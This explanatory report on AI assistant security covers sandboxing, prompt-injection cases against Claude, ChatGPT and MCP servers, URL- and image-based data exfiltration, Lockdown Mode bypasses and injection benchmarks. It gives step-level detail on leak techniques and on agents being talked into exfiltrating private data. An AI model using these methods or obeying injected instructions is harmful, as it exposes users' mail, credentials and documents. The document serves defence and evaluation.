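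The researchers also used the channel in reverse to run commands inside the container, bypassing the chat and its safety checks. They don't report escaping the container, so its other limits seem to have held.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the leak maliciously. A name lookup sends a message to an outside computer, so it needs the same restrictions as any other network access, but the designers had treated it as routine.

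### Claude Code's file and network limits

Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands Claude runs and every program those commands start. It is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. In its documentation, Anthropic gives these defaults:

| Resource | Default inside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Writing files | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added |
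| Reading files | Almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials |
| Network | No outside address until the user, a rule or auto mode's classifier allows it |
| Credentials | No special protection unless the user lists the files and variables to protect |

A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays its requests and checks each destination against a list of allowed domain names. The proxy looks up a name only after it passes this check, and the sandbox blocks the type of traffic that DNS normally uses. A command therefore can't simply send data out through lookups of an attacker's domain names, as the code in ChatGPT's container could.

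The current default limits on reading are loose enough that a command can read the user's SSH keys, which give access to remote computers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) claims that a compromised Claude Code can't steal these keys, but this depends on the network limits stopping it from sending them out.

Claude Code users can deny a command access to a credential or "mask" the credential. With masking, the command receives a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved sites. On macOS, Claude Code blocks masked files completely instead. The web version similarly keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox, and a proxy attaches it only after checking the command's action, such as whether it is sending changes to the right branch. A program that steals the credential inside the sandbox therefore can't use it freely elsewhere, but it can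 still misuse whatever access the proxy allows.

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover every command. If a command fails inside it, Claude can request permission to rerun the command outside, and a rule the user wrote for ordinary use may approve this without a prompt. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. The sandbox also doesn't work directly on Windows. Administrators can close the first two gaps in the settings, and a company that relies on the sandbox should do so.

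In exchange, users see fewer permission prompts. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut them by 84% in its internal use. That should also reduce approval fatigue, although the company didn't measure this.

### Why files and the network both need limits

Suppose a hostile document leads Claude to run a script. If the sandbox limits files but not the network, the script can send out everything it can read, including the project itself. If it limits the network but not files, the script can edit a startup file that the user's terminal loads. The next time the user opens a terminal, the attacker's commands run outside the sandbox with full network access.

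Even the project folder contains such files, so Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing the project's Claude settings, its list of MCP servers and several startup files. Commands can still change the rest of the folder.

Files can also cause harm before the sandbox takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings, which could contain a command, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The fix was to wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

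Having both limits isn't enough if the list of allowed network addresses includes one where an attacker can receive data. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's servers, because the product can't work without them. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could lead Claude to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. The network filter let the upload through because the address was approved. Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's session token, so an upload with the attacker's key now fails.

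The same problem applies to any large site with many account holders. A developer who allows all of GitHub also allows uploads to a stranger's repository. Claude Code's proxy also doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic and relies on the site name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to reach a forbidden site by giving the name of an allowed one.

### Plugins that run on the user's computer

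A sandbox protects best when it can contain everything a tool needs. Local plugins often need access to things outside it, because people install them to work with their own files, databases and applications. Many are MCP servers that the assistant starts as separate programs with all the user's permissions. A malicious update of the kind Plugin4Shell made possible would have those permissions too.

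Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not local MCP servers. Cowork originally ran these servers inside its virtual machine, but Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine broke them, and some had to reach programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

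A user can isolate local servers by running the whole assistant in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. The user then has to work out which files and sites each server needs. If a server needs the entire home folder, isolation won't do much to protect that folder.

### LayerX and Claude Desktop Extensions

Claude Desktop Extensions are local MCP servers packaged to install with one click. On February 9, 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported that an attacker could use a single Google Calendar event to take over a computer that used them. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, these extensions run with full privileges and no sandbox, unlike browser extensions, which are tightly sandboxed.

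In LayerX's test, the user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained plain instructions to download and run code. Claude followed them using another extension, Desktop Commander, which can run commands on the computer. LayerX reported that no confirmation prompt appeared. It counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

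Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes the company as saying the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which servers to run and what to permit. A spokesperson added that the victim would need to have installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts.

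LayerX calls this a "zero-click" attack, which is accurate for the moment of the attack, but the user must have made some risky choices earlier. The severity score is also LayerX's own. Still, a person who lets Desktop Commander run without prompts has agreed to let Claude execute commands, not necessarily to let anyone who can send a calendar invitation do so. Each extension works as its description suggests. The danger comes from combining them, which a one-click installation does little to make clear. A sandbox around Desktop Commander would not have stopped Claude from obeying the event, but it could have kept the downloaded code away from the rest of the computer.

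### The flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Limiting a server's access protects the user only if the server enforces the limit. Anthropic's official MCP server for git let users limit it to one repository (a project's stored files and history). The security company Cyata reports in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* that the server never enforced this limit and used whatever folder the model named in the tool call. An injection in a document or web page could therefore direct it to other folders.

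Cyata found three flaws, each of which came from trusting the arguments the model had chosen:

| Tool or setting | What the server assumed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a repository | Any folder was a suitable place | Anthropic removed the tool |
| The one-repository limit | Calls would stay in the chosen repository | The server checks the real location of each requested path |
| Comparing or switching versions | The argument was the name of a version | The server rejects command options and confirms that the version exists |

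The flaws alone let an attacker read files into the model's context and overwrite or delete files. If the assistant also used a second server that could write files, the attacker could run code. Coding assistants commonly combined such servers, so reviewing each one separately would have missed the worst result.

The reports took almost six months to resolve. Anthropic initially marked Cyata's first report, from June 24, 2025, as informative only. It reopened the case in July after a second report and accepted it in September. Version 2025.9.25 removed the tool that created repositories, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The other two fixes came in December, in version 2025.12.17 according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) and *CVE-2025-68144* (2025). Cyata recommends 2025.12.18 or later, so that is the safer minimum.

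INCIBE lists all three flaws as medium severity, and Cyata doesn't report any real attacks. Still, the one-repository setting only looked like a sandbox. The server's own code enforced it, so a missing check in that code removed the restriction. If the operating system had limited the server to the same folder, the mistake would have exposed only what was in that folder.

### The dispute over local commands

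An assistant starts a local MCP server by running a command from a configuration file, then exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. In MCP, this arrangement is called STDIO. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described the arrangement as a critical design flaw in the official software kits developers use to add MCP to their products.

The kits run whatever command the configuration contains. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but only after running it. A product that lets outsiders edit this configuration also lets them run commands on its computer. OX Security ran commands this way on six live platforms, including the production servers of Letta AI, a service for building agents. Letta's website offered only remote connections, but its servers also accepted local ones.

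OX wants Anthropic to change the kits because one change would protect every product built on them. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists four proposals from OX. Developers would list the permitted commands in a manifest beforehand, and the kits would block high-risk programs. Developers would also have to set an explicit flag before using commands that can vary, and marketplaces would require signed security information.

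Anthropic considers the behaviour expected. It told OX that this isn't a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. Anthropic later revised its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and to make developers responsible for securing their own code. LangChain, whose software OX also examined, called the behaviour expected too.

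Whether Anthropic's argument holds depends on who controls the command. It is reasonable for a personal computer, because a user who adds a local server has chosen to run a program, and the kit needs some way to start it. On a hosted platform, the person entering the command may be a customer or a stranger. The platform owns the computer but never approves a file change, so Anthropic's quoted reply doesn't cover this case.

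Requiring permission also gives little protection if the assistant can change the configuration itself. OX reports that in the coding editor Windsurf, injected text led the assistant to add a new server, and the editor ran the server's command without showing the user what had changed. OX also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but says that attacks on them required some user action. For those products, protection depends largely on whether the prompt includes enough information for the user to make a decision.

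OX's own tests weaken its proposal for a list of permitted commands in the official kits. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already restricted which commands could start a server, but the researchers got around this in one step because one of the permitted commands could run others. A list in the official kits could have the same gap. An explicit flag wouldn't block anything, but it would alert developers who don't realise that a configuration field can run commands. Having the developer fix the commands in advance would be much more secure, but users could no longer add any server they like.

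The scale of the problem is also uncertain. OX cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, but downloads measure how widely developers use the code, and a product that never accepts commands from outsiders isn't open to the hosted attack. The six platforms and the flaws in named products are firmer evidence. Three of the ten affected products on OX's list had patches when OX published it.

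Whoever is right about the kits, a platform can protect itself by refusing commands from its users. If it has to accept them, it can run each user's servers in a separate sandbox with no access to other customers' data.

### What researchers advise

Johann Rehberger, who demonstrated the 2023 theft across two ChatGPT plugins, attacked Claude Code's auto mode in August 2026. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relays his claim that the attack works 80% of the time. The classifier allowed a harmful program to start because the danger was in a file the command loaded, not in the command itself. In a few runs, Claude detected the program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

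Rehberger, with Willison's endorsement, advises running unattended coding agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox. He also recommends restricting outgoing connections, monitoring the agents, and keeping home folders, SSH keys and cloud credentials away from them. OX Security similarly recommends sandboxing MCP services, giving them only the file access they need, and monitoring their tool calls.

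Anthropic also says that sessions with permission prompts switched off should always run inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. For auto mode, it recommends the same boundary as an extra layer but doesn't require it. It adds that the sandbox for shell commands isn't enough for unattended work in either mode, because file tools and local MCP servers run outside it. Rehberger's result is a good reason to use the full boundary in auto mode too.

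Isolating code can make it harder to monitor. Companies often install security software that watches every program on an employee's computer, but this software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that needs to stop an attack in progress therefore has to watch the traffic leaving the virtual machine or put monitoring software inside it.

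## Blocking data theft and phishing through links, images and embedded pages

A sandbox can limit the network access of code that a tool runs, but the assistant's answer appears in a browser or app with its own internet connection. The chat software turns parts of the model's text into links and images, and it usually has to request an image from a server to display it.

### What a web address can carry

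Models format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which an image is a caption followed by a web address. The chat software requests that address and displays whatever comes back. The server receives the whole address, including any data in it. A shop's search page, for example, might have this address:

```
https://shop.example/search?q=red+shoes
```

In the web address of a search page, the part after the question mark contains the visitor's search words. A model under an attacker's influence can put a line from the user's mail in the same part of an address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses people request, so the attacker only has to read the log. If the address is for an image, the image can be a single pixel that the user may never notice.

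A link is safer than an image when it sends no data until the user clicks it, but messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a preview as soon as a link arrives. According to PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence*, a link that an agent posts in these apps can send out private data without a click, and the agent OpenClaw is exposed to this by default on Telegram.

### The image leak in early ChatGPT

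Johann Rehberger reported the image problem to OpenAI on April 9, 2023. OpenAI classed it as something it wouldn't fix, according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. Microsoft fixed the same fault in Bing Chat in May 2023 by blocking most image loading.

Long conversations are awkward to send in a web address. In September 2023, Rehberger showed that attackers could use plugins to avoid this problem. Several ChatGPT plugins could turn text into a document, diagram or video and return a link to the result. An injection led ChatGPT to record the conversation with one of these plugins, so the image request had to include only the link. In one demonstration, the plugin turned the stolen conversation into a video with subtitles.

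OpenAI added a check called `url_safe` in December 2023. Rehberger found ways around it and noticed that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025.

### Permitted sites and content security policies

The strictest defence is to load no images from the web. This blocks all attacks that depend on loading them, but users lose maps, product photos and charts, and an attacker can still try to get users to click a link.

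A less strict defence allows images only from a list of approved domains. On a web page, the usual way to enforce the list is a content security policy (CSP), a set of rules that the chat site sends to the browser along with the page. A simple one might be:

```
img-src      'self' images.example
connect-src  'self'
frame-src    'none'
```

With these rules, the browser loads images only from the chat site and `images.example`. Scripts on the page can exchange data only with the chat site, and the page can't embed other pages. The browser applies the rules to every request, whatever the model has written, so a prompt injection can't change them.

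But a CSP doesn't prevent data theft if an attacker can use a domain on its list. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found that Salesforce's policy still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. They registered it and used an image to extract customer data from Salesforce's assistant, according to Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. Salesforce corrected the list and also stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted domains. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a similar weakness because its browser tool's default list included a service that lets anyone record incoming requests.

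Redirects can also get around a list of trusted sites if the software checks only the first address. Many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at an approved domain and end at the attacker's server. OpenAI gives this as one reason for not relying on such lists. The other is that a strict list produces many warnings about harmless sites, which can train people to click through the warnings.

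### Superhuman and the permitted Google domain

Even a correct list of allowed domains can include a site that accepts data from strangers. Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, had a CSP that blocked images from unknown domains but allowed `docs.google.com`. Google Forms also uses that domain, and a form there can accept an answer contained in a web address, so an image request to that address submits the form.

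PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published on January 12, 2026, describes an attack much like the inbox example. The user asked for a summary of recent emails, one of which was hostile. The assistant's answer included an image whose address pointed to the attacker's form and contained text from other emails. The user didn't have to open the hostile email or click anything. PromptArmor extracted parts of more than 40 emails in one answer and also obtained several sensitive emails in full.

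The browser had followed the policy correctly. A CSP approves the whole domain, so listing `docs.google.com` also approved pages there that strangers can use to collect data. Whoever wrote the list had presumably thought of the domain as a place to read documents.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on the evening of Friday, December 5, 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features on Monday and released a first patch the next day. PromptArmor had also found that the assistant's web search could open any address. A stricter CSP would not have blocked these requests, because a CSP governs what the page loads and the assistant was fetching the addresses itself.

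### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

ChatGPT had the same gap when Radware attacked its deep research feature in 2025. OpenAI already restricted the addresses of images in answers, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages that deep research could open from OpenAI's servers, so stolen data could go to any site.

The agent treated the attacker's URL as suspicious and at first refused to put personal details in it. It agreed after the email described encoding the details as a security measure. Radware believes the layer that carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string. A filter that searches outgoing URLs for names or phone numbers also misses them if the model has disguised them first.

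Radware's report includes the restructuring email that OpenAI later used as its example, and describes the email as one of several working versions. This may be why Radware's success rate was higher than OpenAI's.

OpenAI next restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it found them, without adding anything, even if instructed to. This blocks the simple leak in which the model writes private data into the address.

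Radware got around the rule within weeks. Its *ZombieAgent* describes an attack, first reported to OpenAI on September 26, 2025, in which the hostile email supplied a set of complete web addresses. ChatGPT opened some of them without changing any, and the attacker could reconstruct the data from the server's log of which ones it had opened.

ZombieAgent also exposed a gap in OpenAI's restriction on memory. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat after using a connector, but it could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. A shared file could therefore plant an instruction in memory that restarted the theft in every new conversation. The researchers also used a planted instruction to alter a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Checking addresses would not prevent this, because nothing leaves the chat.

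OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, 2025. According to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user supplied it.

### How much a choice of addresses can reveal

If an assistant may open any of n fixed addresses, its choice can carry at most log2(n) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The number of requests needed to send a secret then has a lower limit:

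```
bits per request  ≤  log2(n)
requests needed   ≥  bits in the secret / log2(n)
```

A random six-digit login code contains about 19.9 bits (log2 of 1,000,000), so an assistant that can choose between two addresses can leak it in 20 requests. With 36 addresses, each request carries up to 5.2 bits, so four requests are enough. With 1,024 addresses, it takes two. Banning the assistant from changing addresses therefore makes theft slower and more conspicuous, but can't stop it if the attacker can see which addresses the assistant opens.

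The formula also shows that limiting repeat requests helps. Rehberger suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. If each of 36 addresses works only once, and the attacker can't rely on the order in which requests arrive, the attacker learns only which addresses the assistant opened. This reveals at most 36 bits per session, roughly enough for a ten-digit phone number. A reliable order would raise the limit to about 140 bits. An attacker with thousands of usable addresses could still steal much more.

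### Safe Url and the public-address rule

OpenAI currently tries to limit which addresses ChatGPT loads automatically. Its crawler, a program that collects web pages the way a search engine does, builds an index without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. ChatGPT can load an address automatically if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user before opening the address. Rehberger believes ChatGPT also accepts any address the user has typed into the chat.

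If the restructuring email leads ChatGPT to write an employee's name into a web address, that address didn't exist before the conversation. The crawler can't have found it, so the request is blocked. This check doesn't depend on judging whether the email is honest or the website respectable. An address that someone published beforehand may still be on the attacker's server, but it doesn't contain anything from this user's mail.

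OpenAI says its wider mechanism, Safe Url, detects when information learned in a conversation would be sent to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Safe Url also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in deep research. Showing the information itself matters because a user can't recognise a name that the model has encoded in a long address.

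With Safe Url, OpenAI aims to guarantee only that the agent won't leak user-specific data "through the URL itself" without the user noticing. OpenAI explicitly does not promise that a page is trustworthy, free of harmful instructions or free of attempts to deceive the user.

The address check also doesn't stop an attacker from leaking data through the choice among n addresses, which OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges, according to Rehberger. The attacker now has to prepare addresses that are already in OpenAI's index, but Rehberger thinks a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages already. He considers the defence a significant improvement and worries more about adoption, since each new feature at OpenAI has to use the check. The early macOS and iOS apps lacked this protection, which suggests that his concern is realistic.

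One test suggests that ChatGPT resists leaks better than the model alone. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports no leaks in 48 valid trials on ChatGPT, in conditions where the model leaked its secret up to 100% of the time when accessed through OpenAI's API. The researchers couldn't see inside ChatGPT, so they don't credit Safe Url or any other specific defence. With only 48 trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%.

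Anthropic similarly barred Claude's page-fetching tool from opening addresses that Claude had composed. The tool could open only those that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. This rule had a similar problem. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had used links on fetched pages to get around it. A hostile site offered Claude a series of links, and Claude's choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages, which blocked this attack but made Claude slightly less able to explore a site.

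### Answers that deceive the user

An attacker can also use the assistant's answer to trick the user into giving up the data. In an early case from 2023, Greshake and colleagues got a false gift-card message from Bing Chat. In May 2026, The Hacker News covered ChatGPhish, a flaw that allowed phishing through ChatGPT's summaries of web pages. Because the text appears as part of the assistant's answer, the user may trust it more than the same words in an email from a stranger.

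Address checks do little to stop phishing. A phishing site can be public and fully indexed, so the public-address rule lets ChatGPT open it. Its address may contain no private data, because the attacker expects the user to type a password after arriving.

When a link is unverified, ChatGPT displays the address and warns that it may include information from the conversation. It advises the user to be sure they trust the link, but the user has to work out whether the site is honest. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts is a reason to expect little from warnings that people see often.

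Salesforce's rule against links to untrusted domains gives stronger protection, because the user never sees a dangerous link. It suits a company assistant that links mainly to the company's own systems, but a general assistant with web search has to link to sites that nobody has reviewed.

### Pages that plugins draw inside the chat

Some plugins can show the user more than text. A ChatGPT app can display a form, a map or search results in the conversation, using small pages that OpenAI calls widgets. Maintainers from OpenAI and Anthropic and the developers of the earlier MCP-UI project proposed a common standard for these pages in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol (2025)). It became the MCP Apps extension.

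A widget is a web page written by an outside company. If the client inserted it directly into the chat page, its scripts could read the conversation and act with the user's login. The client therefore puts it in a sandboxed iframe, a page within a page that the browser treats as separate, so the widget's scripts can't read the chat page or use the cookies that keep the user signed in. The widget and the client communicate only through messages in an agreed format, which the client can inspect.

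HTML that a client inserts directly into a frame inherits the chat page's environment, including rules written for a different purpose, according to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026). Clients therefore nest one frame inside another. The outer frame loads from a separate web address, which gives the widget its own environment.

The frame has its own CSP, which by default allows no outside connections. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* requires developers to declare every outside site the widget uses, with one list for data connections and another for images, scripts, stylesheets and fonts. A reviewer can compare these lists with the widget's purpose. A currency converter, for example, shouldn't need an advertising network.

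According to OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, the company's frame also stops a widget from opening the browser's alert and confirmation boxes, which a user might mistake for messages from ChatGPT. It blocks the browser's clipboard function too, so the widget can't read a password the user has just copied.

A widget can embed other pages only if the developer names the sites and OpenAI's review accepts the reason. An embedded page follows its own CSP, so the widget's lists of allowed sites don't limit which sites that page can contact. A reviewer who checks only the widget could miss where the embedded page sends data.

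The frame doesn't control what happens on the plugin's own server. Anything the user types into a widget's form may go there, and OpenAI places no network limits on that server. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) advises companies to treat all data sent to a custom MCP server as shared externally.

A widget can also draw a convincing fake login form within its own borders. The whitepaper lists misleading interfaces among the risks of custom apps, which OpenAI doesn't vet. OpenAI requires widgets to show clearly which developer made them, but that helps only users who read the label and know that the developer shouldn't be asking for the password.

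Links inside widgets trigger a safety warning too. In *Verifying URLs used in apps*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that users saw the warning on every link to the company's own website, while apps such as Uber's didn't seem to show it. A reply pointed to a setting where developers can declare the domains they link to. Exempting declared domains reduces needless warnings, but those domains then need careful review.

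A cautious client can avoid widgets altogether. The Model Context Protocol documentation requires a plugin's tools to work in clients that don't support MCP Apps, where they return plain text.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT users who want stricter limits can turn on Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on February 13 for business, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts on June 4. OpenAI intends it for people such as executives and security teams and says most users don't need it.

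Lockdown Mode removes most of the ways ChatGPT can contact the outside world, rather than trying to recognise attacks. Contact with the outside world is one of the three capabilities in Willison's lethal trifecta. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* gives the details.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be old or missing |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web |
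| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel | Users can't give it network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, but ChatGPT can still analyse files the user uploads |
| Apps on personal and self-serve business accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | The administrator chooses |
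| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Codex | Network access unchanged |

The browsing limit also prevents the leak that the public-address rule allows. When ChatGPT reads a stored copy of a page, no request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker can't see which of n addresses ChatGPT chose.

Apps are the largest remaining gap, especially in managed workspaces, where Lockdown Mode doesn't turn them all off. OpenAI advises administrators to block even read actions for apps they don't trust, since a read request also sends arguments to the app's server. For trusted apps, OpenAI considers reading less risky than writing. Before allowing a write action, the administrator should be confident that no attacker could see the result. Adding a note to a private file might meet this standard, but posting a comment on a public page would not.

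In the inbox example, a company could allow its mail app to read messages and nothing else. The restructuring email would still reach the model and could distort the summary, but ChatGPT could not send the employee's address through a live web request.

Lockdown Mode removes much of what makes a connected assistant useful, including access to current web pages, deep research, agent mode, and ChatGPT's finance and shopping features. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that it also can't run together with Developer Mode, which people need to test their own MCP servers. Users who set up Lockdown Mode themselves can switch it off for a single chat, which makes it easier to use but leaves that chat without its protection.

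Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praises the design because its limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. He infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI's announcement partly supports this inference, since the company acknowledges there that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some network features. OpenAI labels these features "Elevated Risk", and they include the setting that gives Codex internet access.

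### HTML previews that escaped Lockdown Mode

OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that unforeseen combinations of features could still allow theft in Lockdown Mode. Check Point, which had earlier found the name-lookup leak in ChatGPT's code environment, discovered a flaw of this kind. OpenAI fixed it on September 18, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported it on November 5.

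The fault was in a feature that displays HTML code as a finished page inside ChatGPT. The preview ran in a sandbox that blocked it from accessing ChatGPT's stored data and from contacting outside servers without the user's consent. But the sandbox allowed pop-up windows, which opened outside it. ChatGPT tried to intercept them before they opened, but the researchers found a way to bypass this. The window's content could then send out chat data even with Lockdown Mode on.

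An attack could begin with a crafted prompt, a malicious GPT or a shared chat, and in the desktop app the user didn't have to click anything. The attacker controlled everything in the new window and could, for example, imitate a ChatGPT update to persuade the user to download malware.

The cached browsing and disabled tools worked as designed, but data could still leak through the preview. Intercepting pop-ups was weaker than removing the permission to open them, because the interception had to catch every attempt.

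A week before Check Point's disclosure, Parameter Labs described a separate flaw in the same preview feature. If a signed-in user opened an attacker's shared conversation and clicked the preview once, the attacker's code ran as part of ChatGPT's own website and could take over the account. The code could send requests to ChatGPT with the victim's login, so blocking a list of outside addresses would not have been enough to contain it.

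## How well the defences hold when tested

Check Point and Parameter Labs each needed only one successful attack to show that ChatGPT's HTML preview could fail. Measuring how often a defence fails takes many attacks and an agreed way to count the successes.

### How a test is built

A tester writes user tasks, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader, and builds a simulated environment with the necessary tools. The tester then plants attacks in the text that the assistant will read while doing these tasks. The test needs a clear criterion for whether the assistant carried out each attack's goal, and a measure of how much of the user's work still gets done.

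AgentDojo set this pattern in 2024, and many later tests reuse its tasks or structure. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how it works. The attack goes into marked slots in the environment where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as an email body or a file. After the run, a program checks the environment for effects such as a sent email or a money transfer, so no language model has to judge the result. AgentDojo also gives the assistant the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the assistant can't complete the task even then, its failure to do so under attack is little evidence that the defence works.

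*AgentDojo* had 629 attack cases at its release. Later papers report more than 900, so AgentDojo results in different papers may not come from the same test.

Three measures are standard:

```
benign utility       = user tasks completed / runs without an attack
utility under attack = user tasks completed / runs with an attack
attack success rate  = attacker's goals reached / runs with an attack
```

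Dhouib and colleagues insist on reporting attack success rate alongside measures of how well the assistant does its job. An assistant that stops calling tools gives an attacker few openings, so it can have a very low attack success rate while failing at its tasks.

### AgentDyn

AgentDojo's tasks may make defences look more useful than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in the same format, with tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life.

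| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks | 97 | 60 |
| Attack cases | 629 at release, later over 900 | 560 |
| Tools available per task, on average | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Steps per task, on average | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Applications per task, on average | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Tasks that need a change of plan on the way, by AgentDyn's count | 6 | 60 |

Every AgentDyn task includes at least one genuine outside instruction that the assistant has to follow, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. A defence that discards all outside instructions can do well on AgentDojo but fails on AgentDyn. AgentDyn also puts its attacks in more plausible places. One AgentDojo attack appears in the main text of a woman's own website, where she had no reason to put it. AgentDyn confines the attack on that page to an advertising banner, which a stranger could buy.

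Li and colleagues count only six AgentDojo tasks because they use a narrow definition. They treat "pay the bill in this file" as fixed in advance, because the assistant will always read the file and then send money. Costa and colleagues used a broader definition and counted many more. *AutoDojo* also classes 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as fully specified, so AgentDojo and AgentDyn probably differ less than the table suggests.

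Li and colleagues tested ten defences. These are the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a separately trained version of Llama-3.3-70B.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Marking outside text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
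| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| List of permitted tools | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Most of the low attack success rates come from assistants that could do very little. With DRIFT, which plans in advance but can revise the plan, GPT-4o completed about half as many tasks as it did without it. Meta SecAlign offered the best balance between security and usefulness, although its attack success rate was more than four times the 1.9% it had on AgentDojo.

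CaMeL's scores are zero because its fixed plans don't suit these tasks. It also needs policies written for each new set of tools, which is why *AutoDojo* left it out of its own AgentDyn tests.

Assistants often stopped to ask for confirmation, for example when a task required a one-time code sent by email. Li and colleagues therefore told the assistants to finish without asking. This let the test run unattended, but it removed a safeguard that real products use.

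The AgentDyn paper concluded that nearly all existing defences were far from ready for real use. Dhouib and colleagues' RAISED training has since done much better on the AgentDyn benchmark, but only against the benchmark's own attacks, which are not very strong.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

By default, AgentDyn uses a single attack template that wraps the attacker's goal in text announcing an important message. Li and colleagues concentrated on older models because they think the developers of newer ones, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, have probably trained against this template. They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. AgentDojo's designers also called their attacks relatively simple.

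A fixed attack stays the same after a defence blocks it, so the defence's designer can study it and adjust. A real attacker would also be studying the defence. The designer's advantage grows as a benchmark ages, because its attacks end up in training data. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that their scores are too high for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI has since trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play to look for new weaknesses.

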